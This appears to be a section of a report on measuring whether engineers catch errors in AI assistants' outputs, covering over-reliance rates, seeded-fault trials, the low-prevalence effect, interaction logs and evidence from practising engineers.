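Shen and Tamkin consider three skills important for overseeing AI-written code: finding errors, reading code, and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect remembering exact syntax to matter less, because engineers can easily fix syntax mistakes with a search or an AI query.

Similarly, engineers still need a skill if, without it, they would miss a serious error that no automatic check reliably catches.

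| Skill | Error it can reveal | Still needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Picturing how a structure bends and where its loads go | A blockwork wall that acts as a beam | Yes |
| Estimating a result roughly | Missing load factors | Yes |
| Comparing a model with drawings and the site | The wrong beam spacing, or water behind a wall | Yes |
| Knowing when a formula applies | A slender beam with nothing to stop it buckling sideways | Yes |
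| Tracing a difference to its cause | A wrong assumption behind a plausible number | Yes |
| Doing long calculations by hand | An arithmetic slip | No, if a tested solver does them |
| Remembering the input format of a program | A file that will not run | No, because the program reports the fault |
| Memorising steel section properties | A wrong value in a database | No, if software compares it with the manufacturer's table |

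Some skills in the lower half may still be worth learning once. Working through a frame by hand is slow, but it may be how an engineer learns which members attract the most load. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people seemed to learn more from errors that forced them to understand how Trio worked than from typing mistakes. A graduate probably gains more from finding out why two hand calculations of the same frame disagree than from adding up its loads for the twentieth time.

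## Measuring whether engineers still catch errors

A firm can teach its engineers all these skills and still not know whether they catch an AI assistant's errors, because nobody records the errors they miss. To find out, the firm has to give reviewers some outputs it knows are wrong and count how many they accept.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

The two basic measures are:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / wrong outputs reviewed

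under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected or redone / right outputs reviewed

Suppose a firm's reviewers see 200 outputs, of which 20 are faulty:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound | 153 | 27 | 180 |

Their over-reliance rate is 8/20 = 40% and their under-reliance rate is 27/180 = 15%. The firm needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

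A tool can easily log the acceptance rate, here 161/200 = 80.5%, but that rate doesn't show how many of the accepted outputs were faulty. Another group could accept 16 faulty outputs and 145 sound ones, giving the same rate with twice the over-reliance. Overall accuracy is also misleading. These reviewers made the right decision on 165 of 200 outputs (82.5%), but someone who accepted everything unread would score 90%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 16 of which reported accuracy, and cautions that accuracy alone doesn't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

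Surveys of trust and satisfaction measure attitudes, but over-reliance is a behavior. An engineer may distrust a tool and still accept its output to meet a deadline. People also misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. It also cites evidence that programmers' sense of their own productivity depends on how often they accept suggestions, not how much they produce. A satisfaction survey may therefore reveal little more than the acceptance rate does.

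### Agreement and influence

An engineer who forgets the load factors will probably accept a calculation that omits them, but the tool didn't cause that mistake. To separate the two, researchers ask for an answer before and after people see the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures of this kind:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected to match the AI / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

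relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the reviewers in the example had first worked out their own answers for the 20 faulty outputs and got 15 right. If they kept 11 of those, their relative self-reliance is 11/15 = 73%. They gave up four right answers after seeing the tool's answers, which suggests a problem with the interface. The other four errors they accepted were in cases they had already got wrong on their own, which suggests a need for training.

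Asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing and may change how people review. The firm should therefore ask for one in a separate part of the trial, unless its tool always does so.

### A seeded error trial

A firm could run a trial in these steps:

1. Copy calculations from finished projects, together with their drawings and briefs.
2. Ask two engineers to check separately that the copies are sound.
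3. Plant one fault in some of the copies, and record its type and how serious it would be.
4. Mix the faulty and sound copies in random order.
5. Randomly assign engineers to the interfaces under comparison, and have another group do the same jobs without AI.
6. Record each decision, the reason for it and the time taken. For every group, ask people who don't know who used AI to count the errors left in the finished work.
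7. Some months later, test everyone on similar problems without the tool, to look for deskilling.

The second step matters because reference answers often contain mistakes. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, the best commercial model found about as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on the two easiest levels. If a "sound" calculation has an unnoticed error, the trial will count an engineer who catches it as under-reliant.

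The faults should resemble those the assistant makes in practice, and should need different kinds of checking:

| Type of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying slip | 64.8 kNm becomes 46.8 kNm |
| Missing step | Load factors of 1.0 |
| Wrong input | A 2.4 m strip of floor where the drawing shows beams 3.6 m apart |
| Modelling error | A blockwork wall that acts as a concrete beam |
| Omission | No load case for wind uplift |
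| Broken convention | Aircraft maintenance falls due when flying hours *and* flight cycles reach their limits, instead of when either does |

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on faults that they could not recognise from the code alone. A calculation with such a fault looks correct to someone who doesn't know the convention it breaks.

The firm should report results for each type of fault, since an average could hide that reviewers catch every copying slip but no modelling errors. Detection can also depend on the size of the fault. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of the planted errors when the rating was two points out and 55% when it was four points out.

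A comparison group without AI shows whether the tool makes errors harder to catch or whether they were hard to catch anyway. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) included such a group. When the AI misjudged whether a video game had a defect, testers who used it were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for testers working alone. But when the AI had described the scene correctly and only its verdict was wrong, testers who used it were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% for those working alone. This is a small piece of evidence for showing engineers what the tool found as well as its verdict.

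Twenty faulty outputs are too few to measure the over-reliance rate precisely. If engineers accept 8 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, a firm would need about 80 faulty outputs per interface. It would also need many reviewers, because 80 decisions by one engineer would mostly show how that engineer reviews.

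### Keeping seeded faults out of live projects

Airports already plant fake threats in baggage screeners' live work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test.

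A picture of a gun can't get onto an aircraft, but a seeded beam calculation could reach a contractor. Engineering firms should therefore use copies of finished projects, with several safeguards:

- The trial runs in a separate workspace from which nobody can send, seal or export files.
- Every trial file carries an identifier, and the firm's document system refuses to issue any file that has it.
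- Someone who isn't a reviewer keeps a register of the faults and confirms at the end that every copy is gone.
- Engineers know in advance that trials contain seeded faults, and see all of them at the end of the session.

The identifier doesn't stop an engineer from copying a number by hand from a trial file into a real calculation. That risk is a good reason not to use a project that the same team is still working on.

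### Rare errors

A lower over-reliance rate doesn't always mean better work. The table compares two invented tools with engineers working without AI:

| | Outputs that are wrong | Errors that reviewers miss | Faulty work left | Per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5% | 40% | 2% | 200 |
| Tool B | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 80 |
| Without AI | – | – | 1.5% | 150 |

Reviewers catch most of Tool A's errors but only a fifth of Tool B's. Yet Tool A leaves more faulty work than engineers without AI, and Tool B leaves about half as much. Reviewers would have to catch at least 70% of Tool A's errors to bring its faulty work down to the level of engineers without AI.

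The higher miss rate for Tool B is realistic, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices. The effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because this kept confirming that targets were rare. Few of the studies used rates below 1%, and the published results may overstate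 the effect.

Looking for a shape in a picture is very different from reviewing a calculation. Monitoring an automated system is somewhat closer to it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task manually.

Reviewers may also have good reason to check less when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who knows the tool's error rate and chooses how long to check so as to minimise the total time lost, including time lost later to missed errors. As long as checking is worthwhile, the share of faulty work left is

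κ/(*c* − *R*)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, *c* is the time lost if it gets through and *R* is the time needed to repair it. In Lijo's example, these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, which gives 5/590 = 0.85%. The tool's own error rate is not in the formula. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, this reviewer misses 17% of errors, and with one that is wrong 1% of the time, 85%. Either way, 0.85% of the work is faulty.

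In this model, halving the tool's error rate from 5% to 2.5% only saves checking time, while halving the time it takes to find an error halves the faulty work. This is a strong argument for tools that show their working in a form engineers can check quickly. But the model assumes that reviewers know the error rate and account for the full consequences of a missed error, and many do neither. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

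The rarity of errors also makes trials less realistic. In the example trial, 10% of the outputs are faulty, so engineers will probably catch more errors than they would with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time. But collecting 80 faulty outputs at a realistic 1% would take 8,000 reviews per interface. A firm can reasonably compare interfaces at 10%, but it should expect more over-reliance in daily work than the trial shows.

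### Practice with known faults

Regular seeded faults may help reviewers stay alert. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If a firm seeds only missing load factors, its engineers may therefore get better at noticing missing load factors but not other errors.

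According to its title, the breast-screening study found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Having a second engineer review the work might be a better use of the same time, but two reviewers who both rarely encounter errors may miss the same ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns of this in data labelling, where firms often assume that extra reviewers cancel out individual mistakes.

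### Severity

The comparison between Tools A and B counts all errors equally. Suppose 5 of the 150 faulty outputs produced without AI contain a serious error, compared with 20 of Tool B's 80, because Tool B makes few slips but sometimes chooses the wrong structural model. If a minor error wastes 2 hours and a serious one 1,000, the total loss is 145 × 2 + 5 × 1,000 = 5,290 hours without AI and 60 × 2 + 20 × 1,000 = 20,120 hours with Tool B. The loss is almost four times as large with Tool B, even though it leaves about half as many errors. A firm should set a separate limit for errors that could kill someone rather than convert them into hours.

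For errors that only waste time, Lijo suggests calculating a break-even point by dividing the minutes saved per output by the increase in the share of faulty outputs. If Tool A saves 20 minutes per output and raises the faulty share from 1.5% to 2%, the break-even point is 20/0.005 = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. Tool A is worthwhile only if the average missed error wastes less time than that.

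Telling reviewers which errors matter most may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets carried a higher reward than others, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

### What interaction logs can show

Trials are occasional, but a tool can log how engineers work every day. Each pattern in the log has more than one possible explanation:

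| Log | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds on a page with 40 inputs | The engineer did not check them | The engineer checked a printout |
| No reruns with different inputs | Nobody tested the assumptions | The engineer did a hand calculation |
| Overrides fall from 10% to 3% | Engineers have stopped looking | The tool has improved |

A firm can use seeded faults to test which explanation is more likely. If engineers who spend longer on the inputs also catch more wrong inputs in the trial, a drop in that time is a useful warning sign. If overrides fall but engineers catch as many seeded faults as before, the tool has probably improved.

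Ibrahim and colleagues point out that older measures assume one clear decision to accept or reject, while people who use LLMs often go back and forth and keep only part of an answer. They suggest also measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final version. This measure needs careful interpretation in engineering, because changing a load factor from 1.0 to 1.35 alters a few characters, while rewriting the introduction alters hundreds.

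Logging can also change what it measures. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but didn't remove the effect of rarity. Engineers who know they're being watched may review more carefully than usual, so the logs would make everyday checking look better than it is.

Measures such as time saved do more damage when a firm turns them into targets. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures. One checks it, corrects both and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. A target for time saved would reward the analyst who missed both errors. If the firm instead sets a minimum time on the inputs page, engineers can leave the page open without checking it. A target for overrides would encourage them to reject sound work.

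Using logs to improve the tool is therefore safer than using them to rank engineers. If most people skip the same page, the page probably needs a better design. Airport screeners get individual scores and must retrain if they fall below a standard, but their scores come from planted threats with known answers, which are much fairer evidence than time on a page.

### Evidence from practising engineers

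None of these studies measured how often practising structural or mechanical engineers accept wrong AI outputs. DUCTILE's two engineers had no wrong result to catch. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call for a controlled study that compares engineers' work with and without the agent.

*Controlling Context* (2025) is based on interviews with engineers at a company that designs computer chips. Several had opinions about the accuracy of generative AI, but none saw inaccuracy as a reason not to use it. This may have been reasonable, since testing and verification account for more than half of the effort in chip development and regularly catch errors. Buildings don't go through comparable tests before people move in. Interviews can't show how many errors these engineers missed.

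Results from people who aren't engineers may not carry over to engineers. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay participants, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect less automation bias from engineers. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Three studies that used experts on realistic tasks did find automation bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

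But experts can still miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and about the same share of omissions.

A small firm could add to this evidence with 200 five-minute reviews. These would take about 17 hours of engineers' time, plus the work of preparing the faults. If eight firms each ran the example trial with the same two interfaces, their combined 160 faulty outputs would be enough to detect a drop in over-reliance from 40% to 20%.
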